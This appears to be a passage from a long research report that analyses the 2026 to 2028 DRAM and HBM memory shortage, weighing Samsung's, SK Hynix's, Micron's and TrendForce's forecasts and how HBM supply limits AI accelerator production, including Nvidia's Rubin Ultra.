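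The next table compares the options, with each row making one change to an assumed starting point where HBM takes 30% of wafers at a ratio of 3. The row for new factories is based on the assumption that their output rises steadily over 2028 until it adds 10% to the industry's wafers, for an average of 5% over the year.

| Change | Effect on all DRAM bits in 2028 | Effect on HBM bits |
|---|---|---|
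| A third to a half of wafers move to a process with 25% more bits | +8% to +12.5% | None unless HBM moves too |
| 10% more working HBM stacks per wafer | +1% | +10% |
| Converted NAND space adds 2% more wafers | +2% | +2% |
| New factories add 5% more wafers on average | +5% | +5% |
| HBM's share of wafers falls to 22% | +7% | −27% |
| HBM's share of wafers rises to 33% | −2.5% | +10% |

If HBM's share stays the same, these gains combine to about 17% to 22%. That is close to Micron's forecast for 2028, though partly by luck, since the assumptions are rough. If HBM's share rose by another eight percentage points in 2028, that would subtract about 7%.

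Most of these gains are already in the makers' plans. Extra money in 2027 could convert lines sooner or equip a new cleanroom faster, but in this example, converting half of the wafers instead of a third adds only about four percentage points. Samsung is therefore right that a surge of investment in 2027 would add little to the memory supply in 2028. Its argument is weaker for HBM alone, because makers could still produce considerably more HBM by taking wafers from conventional DRAM, as long as they had the lines to stack it.

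## What "shortage" means, and how sound the forecast to 2028 is

The evidence for a DRAM shortage through 2027 is good, and some of it comes from people who do not sell memory. The evidence for 2028 is weaker. Samsung relied on market research firms for that part of its forecast, and four weeks after the October call, TrendForce, one of the best-known such firms, predicted that DRAM prices would begin to fall at the start of 2028. TrendForce also expects a surplus of NAND in 2027, so Samsung's forecast probably holds for only some of the memory it sells.

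### What counts as a shortage

Memory is in shortage when buyers want more of it at the current price than makers can deliver. Suppose makers can deliver 100 units and buyers want 120. If the price rises until buyers want only 100, the shortage ends even though memory costs more, so a high price alone doesn't show that there is a shortage.

A shortage lasts only if something keeps the price from rising until demand matches supply, and in 2026 contracts did so. Makers and customers fix HBM prices for a year, and long-term agreements limit how far other prices can move. *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲* (蘇, 2026), a summary of TrendForce's research, reports that these agreements kept some sellers' server memory prices from rising as much as the market average. Buyers on such terms want more memory than they can get. On the spot market, where traders sell for immediate delivery, a buyer can usually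 find memory at some price.

Low stocks are not the same as a shortage. A company that normally keeps twelve weeks of memory and has only six is vulnerable to a late delivery, but the market is in balance if deliveries match what buyers use. The change in stocks is more useful to know than their level. Stocks fall when buyers use memory faster than they receive it. When buyers rebuild their stocks, they order more than they use, which makes demand look stronger than it is.

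Makers can also ration, filling the orders of their largest customers and cutting everyone else's. In October 2026, industry sources expected DRAM supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30% to 50% for two to three quarters, according to *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026). That range probably describes what smaller buyers without long-term contracts will receive. It can't describe total output, because Samsung expected to ship 15% to 20% more DRAM in the fourth quarter. A month earlier, *Memory makers tighten supply as DRAM price rally extends into 2027* (Han, 2026), which featured Gerry Chen, general manager of the module maker Team Group, had linked a worsening imbalance in 2027 to the contracts that makers kept signing. Module makers feel the cuts first, but they aren't neutral sources, because they also hold chips that gain value when prices rise.

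### The latest measurements

A shortage should show up in the share of orders that makers fill, in inventories and in contract prices.

| Measure | Latest value | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| HBM orders filled | Less than half at SK Hynix (October 2026) | May include duplicate requests |
| Buyers' stocks, servers and phones | Falling fast or running out (November 2025) | A year old |
| Buyers' stocks, consumer DRAM | Buyers using up stock rather than ordering (November 2026) | Covers a small part of the market |
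| Contract price, conventional DRAM | Up 10% to 15% in the fourth quarter of 2026 | Contracts limit some increases |
| Contract price, NAND | Up 15% to 20% in the fourth quarter of 2026 | Forecast to turn down within a quarter |
| Retail spot price, DDR4 and DDR5 | Beginning to fall in China (late October 2026) | Says little about servers |

The first figure comes from SK Hynix's October call, in which the company said, after a question about HBM, that customers wanted more than twice what it could supply (董, 2026, *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*). Duplicate requests could inflate that figure a lot. For example, two makers might each be able to supply 50 units to customers who need 120 in total. If the customers ask each maker for 100 to be safe, each sees demand at twice its supply, although together they can meet 83% of the real need.

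SK Hynix gave better evidence on the same call. It said some customers plan to use stacks of eight layers instead of twelve to get more stacks, and therefore more accelerators, from the same amount of memory. Redesigning a product this way means accepting less memory in each stack, while asking for extra supply requires no such sacrifice.

There is much less information about inventories. TrendForce's *DRAM Market Bulletin* (19 November 2025) found that server makers' stocks were declining rapidly and that phone brands were running out of some specifications. TrendForce also tracks the memory makers' own stocks, but it sells those figures to subscribers. According to 蘇, phone makers had used up the memory they had bought cheaply by the fourth quarter of 2026, and laptop makers were about to.

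Contract prices have risen sharply, but the increases are getting smaller. DRAM prices rose by about 80% in the second quarter of 2026 and 40% in the third, according to 东方财富网's *机构：预估Q4 DRAM合约价环比涨20%* (2026). The article's forecast of another 20% in the fourth quarter is based on press reports that TrendForce had collected, whereas TrendForce's own survey gives 10% to 15% for conventional DRAM. At the midpoint of the survey's range, fourth-quarter prices would be about 2.8 times those of the first quarter (1.8 × 1.4 × 1.125).

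The slowdown may be happening because contracts are holding prices down while the shortage gets worse, or because high prices are driving buyers away and so ending the shortage. Both seem to be happening, in different markets. Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) reports that price limits affect server memory, while consumer electronics makers increasingly struggle to absorb the cost.

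Micron's consumer business shows how hard it can be to tell rationing from weak demand. It earned an 88% margin but was the only Micron unit to ship less memory in the quarter, according to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Micron now has an 88% margin on consumer memory*. PC makers were still buying actively, so Micron was probably rationing them.

### What the three makers forecast

Samsung made its forecast on 30 July 2026, three months before the October call. Jaejune Kim said then that the gap between supply and demand would widen in 2027, and Chen reports that he expected the shortage to persist through 2028. Samsung repeated both predictions in October but attributed the one about 2028 to research firms. The other two large makers are at least as confident that the shortage will last.

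| | Samsung | SK Hynix | Micron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | Wider gap in 2027, tight in 2028 | Shortage through 2030 | Fiscal 2027 and 2028 much tighter than 2026 |
| HBM for 2027 | Sold out, prices settled | Volumes and prices settled | Mostly agreed |
| All memory for 2027 | Not disclosed | More than 50% under long-term agreements | More than 75% committed |
| Later years | Aims for 60% to 70% of 2030 capacity under long-term agreements | More than 50% of 2028 under such agreements | Most current talks concern 2028 |

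*SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil* (Nam, 2026) gives SK Hynix's forecast and contract coverage. The company also called its DRAM and HBM "effectively sold out" through 2029, but it included volumes it was still negotiating. Samsung used the phrase more strictly. Micron's fiscal years end around the beginning of September, so its forecast doesn't cover the last months of 2028.

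All three companies gain when buyers believe in a long shortage, because worried customers sign five-year contracts, pay deposits and accept higher prices. What customers have committed to is therefore better evidence than the companies' forecasts. Micron's 26 long-term agreements oblige customers to pay for the agreed volume, and they account for much of its roughly $150 billion in contracted future revenue. Customers have backed the agreements with $32 billion, mostly in cash, according to 华尔街见闻's report of Micron's September call. Buyers who put down that much money must think memory will stay scarce, although they could all be wrong.

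SK Hynix also forecast that DRAM demand would grow by a mid-20s percentage in 2027, but it counted only demand that the industry can meet. The figure is effectively a forecast of supply, so comparing it with the low-20s percentage growth in shipments that Micron expects doesn't show how large the shortage will be.

### What independent forecasters expect

In July, TrendForce agreed with Samsung that DRAM supply would tighten in 2027 and prices would keep rising. By November it was more cautious. On November 25 it forecast that the shortage would last through 2027 but that price increases would shrink each quarter. Two days later it published two scenarios for 2028, which すまほん!!'s *メモリ価格高騰、2027年後半以降終了か？* (2026) describes in detail. The table combines these scenarios with the quarterly estimates in EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026).

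| Quarter | Conventional DRAM price, main scenario | Pessimistic scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2026 | +10% to 15% | Same |
| First quarter of 2027 | +5% to 10% | Not specified |
| Second quarter of 2027 | +3% to 8% | Not specified |
| Third quarter of 2027 | 0% to +5% | Not specified |
| Fourth quarter of 2027 | 0% to +5% | Starts to fall |
| First quarter of 2028 | Starts to fall | Keeps falling, faster over 2028 |

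In the main scenario, makers keep increasing output through 2028 while growth in server shipments slows. The shortage eases and contract prices fall for every type of conventional DRAM.

Early in the fourth quarter, companies in the supply chain had begun to review their plans for 2027 and 2028, and TrendForce gives three reasons. The US midterm elections might slow data centre construction. Nvidia might change how it helps finance neoclouds, the smaller cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI hardware. And new US export rules could limit Chinese companies' access to advanced chips and rented computing power.

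Other forecasters also treat 2027 and 2028 differently. Counterpoint expects prices to stabilise around the middle of 2027. In November, the investment bank Goldman Sachs cut its target prices for Samsung and SK Hynix shares. It expected a strong 2027, with possibly the tightest DRAM supply in fifteen years, but was cautious about 2028. 第一财经's *机构：需求能见度低、供应链转趋保守，2028年DRAM合约价走跌风险升温* (2026) links to a summary of Goldman's report.

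TrendForce may not have been among the unnamed research firms behind Samsung's 2028 forecast. But if Samsung combined forecasters' opinions again in December, it would find less agreement that supply will be tight in 2028 than it reported in October.

TrendForce has changed its estimate of the 2027 memory market so much within a year that its new forecast for one quarter in 2028 could easily be wrong. *Agentic AI Drives Structural Expansion in Memory Demand* (TrendForce, May 2026) raised the 2027 estimate by about half, from $843 billion to more than $1.28 trillion. TrendForce described its November forecasts as cuts, but they still add up to $1.57 trillion ($1.15 trillion for DRAM and $419 billion for NAND).

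The predicted 69% growth in DRAM revenue in 2027 would require almost no rise in prices from their level at the end of 2026. If contract prices stayed at that level, the 2027 average would be about 39% above the 2026 average, because most of the increase came during 2026. With 22% more memory shipped, revenue would grow by 70% (1.39 × 1.22 = 1.70). The calculation is rough, since it applies the contract prices of conventional DRAM to all DRAM, but it shows why record sales in 2027 would not confirm Samsung's forecast of a wider gap.

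### NAND as a warning

TrendForce expects NAND contract prices to rise 15% to 20% in the last quarter of 2026, fall by up to 5% the following quarter, and then decline for all products from the second quarter of 2027. The change began when Chinese cloud companies, which were short of GPUs and already had inventory, cut their 2027 orders for data-centre SSDs by more than North American companies added. 권 (2026) also reports in *삼성·SK, 내년 낸드값 하락 전망…D램 상승 폭도 줄어* that NAND makers will raise output by 25% to 30%.

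Chinese cloud companies also cut their orders for server DRAM, except under long-term agreements, but North American companies quickly bought what they gave up. This is strong evidence of a real DRAM shortage, because large buyers took additional memory when they got the chance. It also shows how much the shortage depends on those buyers. GeekRadar's *Why SSD flash could get cheaper a year before RAM does* (2026) attributes the different timetables for DRAM and NAND to who buys the memory that cloud companies give up.

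DRAM is better protected from a surplus than NAND because HBM takes a growing share of DRAM wafers. Still, prices can go from double-digit increases to declines in one quarter, with little warning. Samsung was reporting many additional requests for NAND only weeks before TrendForce predicted the surplus.

### Data-centre spending and AI agents

How long the DRAM shortage lasts depends mainly on spending by hyperscalers, the companies that run very large data centres. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026) forecast in August that the large cloud companies' capital spending would grow 98% in 2026 and another 50% in 2027. SK Hynix expects growth of more than 60% in 2027, and says the electrical capacity these companies have secured will more than double. Morgan Stanley estimates that spending will reach $1.2 trillion worldwide in 2027, with more than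 half going to memory.

An increase in spending does not mean an equal increase in equipment. TrendForce put memory at 47% of the cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. The table sets total spending in 2025 at 100 units.

| | 2026 | 2027 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | 198 | 297 | +50% |
| Memory | 93 | 202 | +117% |
| Everything else | 105 | 95 | −9% |

On these figures, memory would take all the growth in spending in 2027, and cloud companies would spend less on processors, buildings and power than in 2026. That is hard to reconcile with a doubling of electrical capacity, so the 68% is probably too high. But even at a much lower share, memory would still take a large part of the added spending, and much of that would go toward higher prices. If budgets stop growing, the companies will have to buy less memory or less of everything that goes with it.

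TrendForce attributes the growth in demand mainly to AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. As an agent works, it adds to the text that the model must keep in its key-value cache, which takes up more memory. Agents also run programs and search files on ordinary servers, which use conventional DRAM. 蘇 reports that cloud companies ordered more of this DRAM as server processors became easier to get.

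Software can reduce these needs considerably. *TurboQuant* (Zandieh, Daliri and colleagues, 2025) compressed the key-value cache from the usual 16 bits per number to 3.5, with no loss of quality in its tests. In the earlier example of a 70-billion-weight model, this would shrink each long context from 42.9 gigabytes to 9.4, so an accelerator with 288 gigabytes of memory could hold contexts for fifteen users instead of three. The reduction is smaller for operators that already store the cache in 8 bits, and the method does not shrink the model's weights.

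Whether such methods reduce total demand for memory depends on how much more people use AI as its cost falls. If serving a user takes a fifth of the memory and the lower cost attracts more than five times as many users, demand rises. So far, growth in use has outweighed the savings. TrendForce made its large upward revision about a year after *TurboQuant* appeared. The savings would matter more if growth in AI use slowed, because operators could then serve the remaining growth with memory they already owned.

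### Phones and PCs

High prices are already reducing demand for consumer devices. Phone shipments in China fell 15% in the third quarter of 2026 from a year earlier, according to the research firm IDC (cited in 王, 2026, *三星电子三季度业绩低于预期，股价一度跌超6%*). TrendForce says phone makers worldwide keep cutting production. The memory they don't buy goes to servers, because memory makers earn more there and have already begun to move capacity to server memory.

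When phone and PC makers buy less DRAM, the shortage eases only a little. For example, if they bought a third of all DRAM and cut their purchases by 15%, they would free 5% of the supply, which is less than a quarter of one year's growth in output.

Unlike phone makers, PC makers keep buying memory even though they expect weaker laptop sales, because they fear tighter supply in 2027. Part of today's demand therefore depends on the forecast of a shortage. If PC makers come to believe TrendForce's prediction for 2028, they will have a reason to buy less and wait.

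### CXMT and other Chinese supply

ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's largest DRAM maker, could add memory that the three leading makers don't control. In December 2025, TrendForce projected that CXMT's output would grow much faster than the industry average because of improvements in its manufacturing processes and product mix. CXMT has since listed its shares in Shanghai. South Korean chip shares fell in July, partly because of CXMT's strong debut and reports that a Chinese state-owned company had begun mass-producing lithography machines, which print circuits on wafers (Kim).

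CXMT's next step may be a denser memory cell. Engineers measure a cell's area in multiples of F², the square of the smallest feature they can print, and current DRAM uses 6F². A 4F² cell would take a third less area, so the same space could hold up to 50% more cells. Chinese media reported in October that CXMT was close to introducing the design and would aim it at high-end server memory. Micron's president replied that his company had studied 4F² for twenty years and saw no practical benefit. Micron competes with CXMT and so has a reason to play down the design, but SK Hynix is also still developing 4F² while getting as much as it can from 6F². Large volumes of 4F² memory from CXMT before the end of 2028 therefore seem unlikely.

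Even fast growth at CXMT would increase the world's DRAM supply only moderately. If CXMT makes 8% of the world's DRAM bits and grows by 50% a year while everyone else grows by 22%, supply in 2028 would be about 4% higher than if CXMT had also grown by 22%. Most of the extra supply would be conventional DRAM, since making HBM in China has its own problems.

An additional 4% could still matter if the shortage were already easing. Chinese companies that buy from CXMT also leave more Korean and American memory for other buyers. In consumer DRAM, Taiwan's Nanya and Winbond are already filling part of the gap that the large makers have left.

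### Earlier booms

The last two memory booms ended in surplus. The contract price of a standard DDR4 chip fell by about two-thirds between late 2018 and the end of 2019. Demand rose again when people bought PCs to work from home during the pandemic, then fell in 2022 while memory makers were still expanding. By the autumn of 2023, prices had again fallen by about two-thirds. Samsung's semiconductor division lost almost 15 trillion won that year, and all three large makers cut production.

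Both times, makers had invested because prices were high, and buyers had ordered more than they needed. When demand slowed, buyers drew on their stocks, so orders fell much further than use did.

Several things are different now. Customers have paid large deposits, and *SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand turning memory into a contracted* (Hsiao, 2026) describes an industry that is, for now, moving from boom and bust to contracts. HBM's growing need for wafers and the lack of cleanrooms also limit supply.

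To avoid another surplus, SK Hynix plans to put up factory buildings early but open their cleanrooms in stages and add equipment only as demand requires, according to 권 and 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"[컨콜종합]*. Samsung has a similar plan. This gives each company a chance to stop expanding before a surplus develops, but by 2028 the industry will have buildings it can equip in months rather than years. If prices are still high, every maker will want to equip them, and a surplus could develop faster than in earlier cycles.

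Demand is also more concentrated than it was in 2018, when phones and PCs took a larger share of memory. If a handful of cloud companies slowed their buying in 2028, it would affect most of the market at once.

### Why Samsung's shares fell

Samsung's shares were down 6.1% by 10:30 on the morning of the October results, leaving the company worth 30% less than at its peak in early June. Investors had already expected high profits. 王 cites an industry observer who thought investors were worried that price increases were slowing and that AI companies might not be able to keep spending so much. Net profit was also below forecast, at 75.2 trillion won instead of 89.1 trillion.

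The fall in Samsung's shares is weaker evidence about the shortage than it seems, because SK Hynix's shares had risen 10.9% the day before, after the company predicted an even longer shortage. The two companies differed mainly in their results, with SK Hynix's operating profit beating forecasts by about 8% and Samsung's net profit missing them by 16%.

The longer decline from June is better evidence of doubt about the boom. *Record profits fail to impress Samsung investors* (Lee, 2026) reports that Samsung's shares fell 2.4% when it published its preliminary results on 8 October, and that foreign investors had been net sellers for eight trading days. Even so, the shares had almost quadrupled since September 2025. Investors still expected very large profits, but for a shorter period than they had in June.

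On the October call, Samsung cited the time needed to build and equip factories in response to fears that the boom had peaked, according to 이. That addresses shareholders' July worry about overinvestment well, but it does little to address doubts that AI companies can keep spending, because slow construction protects prices only while demand holds up.

### How the shortage could end sooner

The shortage will end if demand grows more slowly than supply for long enough, even if demand never falls. The figures in the next table are invented, except for supply growth of 22% a year. In the table, buyers want 10% more memory in 2026 than makers can deliver, and demand grows 25% in 2027.

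| Year and case | Supply | Demand | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 100 | 110 | 10 |
| 2027 | 122 | 138 | 16 |
| 2028, demand grows 25% again | 149 | 172 | 23 |
| 2028, demand grows 8% | 149 | 149 | 0 |
| 2028, use grows 17% but buyers run down four weeks of stock | 149 | 149 | 0 |

The last row is the most worrying for memory makers. Use of memory still grows by 17%, but the shortage disappears because buyers use up four weeks' worth of their own stock. TrendForce's pessimistic scenario is similar. Server makers cut purchases in response to weaker forecasts, companies throughout the supply chain reduce stocks, and neoclouds invest less or merge. Prices then start to fall in the last quarter of 2027.

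There are good arguments for a shortage in 2027, when the new factories will add little supply, but they are less persuasive for 2028. Supporters of Samsung's forecast can argue that buyers have little stock to run down after a year of shortage, and that North American companies took the DRAM that Chinese companies released. Long-term agreements also already cover more than half of SK Hynix's output for 2028. However, a buyer with a five-year contract can still stop buying outside it, as the Chinese cloud companies did, and stocks can recover during 2027 if large customers receive more than they use.

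A shortage of DRAM through most of 2027 is therefore likely, and Samsung may well be right that the gap between supply and demand will widen before it narrows. The chance that supply stays tight throughout 2028 is closer to even. A shortage is less likely in the second half of that year than in the first, because more new factories will be running.

Falling prices in 2028 would not make memory cheap. TechRadar's *Ready for a return to 'pre-AI pricing' with RAM?* rightly advises readers to temper their expectations. Contract prices almost tripled between the first and last quarters of 2026, so they would have to fall by nearly two-thirds to return to their first-quarter level.

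HBM may also stay scarce for longer than conventional DRAM. Micron expects HBM demand to grow faster than that for other DRAM until 2028, and TrendForce's forecast of falling prices is for conventional products. But if conventional DRAM becomes less profitable, makers with spare stacking lines will have a stronger reason to move wafers to HBM.

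## How memory limits the number of AI accelerators

Putting an AI accelerator into service takes a processor, HBM, packaging and a data centre with enough electricity. The scarcest of these limits the number of accelerators in use. HBM has probably been the scarcest component since 2025, but designers can make more accelerators from the same supply by putting less HBM in each one. Nvidia is considering doing this with shorter HBM stacks in its next accelerator, Rubin Ultra.

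### The scarcest input

Foundries make the processors on advanced logic wafers, and TSMC has about 90% of that business. TSMC also packages most leading accelerators, using an interposer-based process called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). The table uses invented numbers to show how the inputs combine.

| Input | Accelerators it would allow |
|---|---|
| Processors | 14 million |
| Packaging | 12 million |
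| Data centres with power | 11 million |
| HBM | 10 million |

In this case, 10 million accelerators go into service. With 30% more HBM, the total would rise only to 11 million, because electricity would then be the limit.

The research group Epoch AI, in *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), identifies packaging as the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, when Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon together used nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS output. TSMC then almost doubled its CoWoS capacity during 2025, and HBM became the bottleneck. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers took more than 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM supply in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic wafers. They could get more logic wafers by outbidding makers of phone and PC chips, but getting more HBM required new production capacity.

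The 90% figure is weaker evidence of scarcity than it seems. Accelerator designers are almost the only buyers of HBM, so they would take most of it even in a glut. Epoch AI also measures HBM supply by market value, which doesn't show how much the factories could have made. And the four designers' share rose in early 2025 partly because new US export controls removed Chinese buyers, which by itself would have made HBM easier to get. Major customers' reported offers to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, including the lithography machines, are stronger evidence of scarcity.

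Sources from 2026 differ on the main bottleneck. In May, Epoch AI expected the memory bottleneck to last through 2027 and logic wafers to become a more serious limit as Rubin and other new accelerators move to 3-nanometre processes. In August, TrendForce's *DRAM Supply to Remain Tight in 2027* (2026) forecast that HBM supply would not keep up with demand in 2027. But in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, an article on an International Energy Agency report, Morales (2026) calls power grids the real bottleneck.

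Companies need HBM to build accelerators and electricity to run them, so a shortage of either can limit how many they use. If electricity had been a much tighter limit than HBM for long, unused accelerators would have piled up and buyers would have cut their orders. There is little sign of that in late 2026, so HBM is probably the tighter limit worldwide, even if some data centres are waiting for a grid connection.

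### How to tell whether HBM is the limit

Samsung could sell out of HBM even if another input limited the number of accelerators, because designers order their inputs in matching amounts. Suppose TSMC can package only 10 million accelerators with eight stacks each. Designers will then order 80 million stacks. If memory makers had planned to produce exactly that many, they would all sell out, but producing another million stacks would not increase the number of accelerators.

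HBM limits accelerator production only if more HBM would allow more accelerators to be built. One sign would be processors or packaging lines sitting idle for lack of memory. Epoch AI estimates that foundries make the processors about 16 weeks before the finished accelerator ships, and that packaging happens about eight weeks before. If HBM is short, processors should therefore pile up between those two stages, and accelerator shipments should jump about two months after HBM deliveries do. Designers may also accept less or slower memory in each accelerator to build more of them.

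Sales figures from autumn 2026 suggest that the number of HBM4 stacks did not limit Rubin's first shipments. On 1 December, Nvidia said it was shipping more than 1,000 racks of Vera Rubin, the system built around the Rubin GPU, each month. A standard rack has 72 GPUs with eight stacks each, so 박 (2026) calculates in *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'* that these shipments require 576,000 stacks a month.

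Bernstein estimates that Samsung alone sold about $5.2 billion of HBM4 in the third quarter. Even at $4 per gigabit, the price that Counterpoint expects HBM4 to approach, a 36-gigabyte stack costs $1,152, so Samsung would have sold about 4.5 million stacks. That is enough to build 1,000 racks a month for almost eight months, or longer if the price was lower. A simple lack of stacks is therefore unlikely to explain the pace of Rubin's first months, though this doesn't prove a surplus, because Nvidia may have been stocking up for much larger shipments in 2027 and other designers buy HBM4 too.

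Stacks that were fast enough may have been harder to get. In October, Nvidia lowered the memory bandwidth in Rubin's published specifications by 13%, from 22 terabytes per second to about 19. 이 (2026), in *엔비디아, 베라 루빈 HBM4 대역폭 13% 하향…삼성·SK하이닉스 공급 확대 기대*, interprets the change as a way to secure early volume and good yields. Wccftech reports rumours that base dies from SK Hynix and Micron had trouble with the higher speed. If the lower target lets at least 15% more stacks qualify (1 ÷ 0.87 ≈ 1.15), the total bandwidth of Nvidia's accelerators does not fall, even though each one is slower.

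### The memory in each accelerator

The table gives the makers' announced configurations. The last column gives the number of DRAM dies, which is the capacity divided by 3 gigabytes per die, or by 4 for the denser dies expected in HBM4E.

| Accelerator | Stacks | Capacity | Bandwidth | DRAM dies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B300 | 8 of HBM3E, 12 layers | 288 GB | 8 TB/s | 96 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 8 of HBM4, 12 layers | 288 GB | about 19 TB/s | 96 |
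| Nvidia Rubin Ultra, original plan | 16 of HBM4E | 1 TB | not final | about 256 |
| AMD MI400 series | 12 of HBM4, 12 layers | 432 GB | 19.6 TB/s | 144 |
| Google TPU v7 (Ironwood) | 8 of HBM3E, 8 layers | 192 GB | 7.4 TB/s | 64 |

AMD's figures, from its first announcement of the series in June 2025, imply about 1.6 terabytes per second from each stack, compared with 2.4 for Nvidia's Rubin. AMD matches Nvidia's total bandwidth by using 50% more stacks, so each stack can be slower, but each accelerator needs 48 more memory dies than Rubin.

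The figures for Rubin Ultra come from Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia demonstrates Rubin Ultra tray* and TweakTown's *NVIDIA's next-gen Rubin GPUs enter production*. Each Rubin Ultra package would have used nearly three times as many memory dies as a Rubin GPU, but also twice as many processor chips.

### Eight layers instead of twelve

The number of accelerators that a supply of DRAM dies can equip is

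accelerators = dies ÷ (layers per stack × stacks per accelerator)

Suppose memory makers have 960 million good dies of 24 gigabits each, and every accelerator has eight stacks running at 2 terabytes per second.

| | Twelve layers | Eight layers | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacks | 80 million | 120 million | +50% |
| Accelerators | 10 million | 15 million | +50% |
| Memory per accelerator | 288 GB | 192 GB | −33% |
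| Total memory | 2.88 billion GB | 2.88 billion GB | none |
| Bandwidth per accelerator | 16 TB/s | 16 TB/s | none |
| Total bandwidth | 160 million TB/s | 240 million TB/s | +50% |

Bandwidth per accelerator stays the same because it depends on the connections in the base die, and a shorter stack has just as many. Shorter stacks also waste fewer dies. At the 99% bonding yield assumed earlier, about 92% of eight-layer stacks work, compared with 89% of twelve-layer stacks. With this difference included, the same number of dies entering stacking would supply about 56% more accelerators, instead of 50% more.

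To build the extra 5 million accelerators, memory makers would need another 40 million base dies, and designers would need 50% more processors and packages. If data centres used 3 kilowatts per accelerator, including cooling, total power would rise from 30 gigawatts to 45. For comparison, 93 large AI data centres have a projected capacity of around 50 gigawatts, according to the headline of Morales's article.

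If packaging capped the total at 12 million accelerators, using only eight-layer stacks would leave 192 million dies unused. The designer would do better to build 6 million of each kind, which would use all 960 million dies. Shorter stacks are therefore most useful when HBM is much scarcer than the other inputs.

The larger fleet may serve fewer users even with the same total memory, because each accelerator that works alone needs its own copy of the model. In the earlier example, a 70-billion-weight model used 140 gigabytes for its weights and 42.9 gigabytes for each long context. The next table shows how many such contexts each fleet could hold at once.

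| Accelerators sharing one copy of the model | 10 million with 288 GB | 15 million with 192 GB |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 million | 15 million |
| 2 | 50 million | 37.5 million |
| 72 | 67 million | 66 million |

An accelerator with 192 gigabytes of memory has only 52 left after loading the weights, enough for one long context, while one with 288 has room for three. When a rack of 72 accelerators shares a single copy of the weights, they take up so little of the total memory that the smaller accelerator's disadvantage almost disappears. Eight-layer memory is therefore far more practical in racks that link many GPUs closely than in separate servers. Customers with smaller systems would lose more, and *Nvidia tests leaner Rubin Ultra memory designs* (Li, 2026) suggests that cloud providers might have to reconsider how many GPUs they need for large models.

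### Nvidia's options for Rubin Ultra

Until mid-2026, Nvidia planned to use twelve-layer HBM4E in Rubin Ultra, which is due in the second half of 2027. TrendForce reports that in the third quarter Nvidia also began to evaluate eight-layer HBM4E and both eight- and twelve-layer HBM4. *HBM 부족에 엔비디아도 사양 조정…'루빈 울트라' 메모리 축소 검토* (권, 2026) cites a report by The Information that Nvidia had tested at least three versions of Rubin Ultra, some with only 192 or 256 gigabytes of memory.

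For the same number of stacks, the cut in memory is probably between a third and a half. The samples very likely had eight stacks, because eight stacks of eight layers hold exactly 192 gigabytes with 24-gigabit dies and 256 with 32-gigabit dies. With twelve layers of 32-gigabit dies, eight stacks would hold 384 gigabytes. The terabyte Nvidia had announced was for a package with 16 stacks, so comparing the samples with it probably overstates the cut, at three-quarters or more.

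*삼성·SK, 내년 2월 HBM4 8단 양산 출하...엔비디아향 공급* (장, 2026) reported on 26 October that Samsung and SK Hynix aimed to start volume shipments of eight-layer HBM4 to Nvidia around the second quarter of 2027. The headline gives February, but the article gives the second quarter throughout. An unnamed source expected Nvidia to use both eight-layer HBM4 and eight-layer HBM4E in Rubin Ultra, depending on rack size. The source also thought twelve-layer HBM4 would remain the main product through 2026 and eight-layer stacks would gain a much larger share from mid-2027.

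Samsung and SK Hynix have already qualified their twelve-layer HBM4 with Nvidia, but the eight-layer version needs its own qualification, which another source told 장 was easier to pass. The plan has been delayed once, since some in the industry had expected shipments in the second half of 2026.

It is less clear how far the shortage explains the change. TrendForce attributes it to the shortage of DRAM wafers and to doubts about when twelve-layer HBM4E will pass its tests and reach good yields. 장 attributes it more to heat and low yields in twelve-layer stacks. Heat would be a reason to use fewer layers even if HBM were plentiful. TrendForce also reports that Nvidia's main aim for Rubin Ultra is faster memory and that higher shipments are secondary. The switch is therefore good evidence that tall stacks are hard to get in large numbers, but it doesn't prove that Nvidia is giving up memory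 mainly to build more GPUs.

For speed, the generation of HBM matters more than the number of layers. TrendForce expects HBM4E to reach 14 to 16 gigabits per second per connection, and improved HBM4 to reach 11 to 12. Eight stacks would then provide 29 to 33 terabytes per second with HBM4E, or 23 to 25 with improved HBM4. Nvidia has announced a custom version of HBM called NVHBM. According to SamMobile (2026), Nvidia wants NVHBM to use an eight-layer HBM4E design to improve yields and ease the shortage.

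Three days after 장's report, Samsung announced that its 2027 supply was sold out, so its plan probably already includes eight-layer stacks. But Nvidia had not settled the specification in August, so a late change could still alter how many accelerators that supply will equip.

### HBM's share of the cost

Expensive memory gives designers another reason to use less of it. Epoch AI estimates that HBM grew from 52% of the component cost of leading accelerators in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025. Packaging fell from 19% to 15%, and the processor stayed at 13% to 14%. The four large American designers spent about $52 billion on components in 2025, up from $22 billion in 2024, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. These figures cover only the accelerators, not racks, networking or buildings.

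Suppose an accelerator's components cost 100 in late 2025, including 63 for HBM. If the price of HBM doubles, as KB expects Samsung's average price to do in 2027, the total rises to 163. Using eight-layer stacks instead of twelve-layer ones cuts the amount of HBM by a third, which brings the total down to 121. In the worked example, the designer would then pay 11% more in total for 15 million accelerators with eight-layer stacks than for 10 million with twelve-layer stacks. *Nvidia reportedly shifts Rubin Ultra toward 8-high HBM as memory costs rise* (Wang, 2026) also links Nvidia's interest in shorter stacks to cost.

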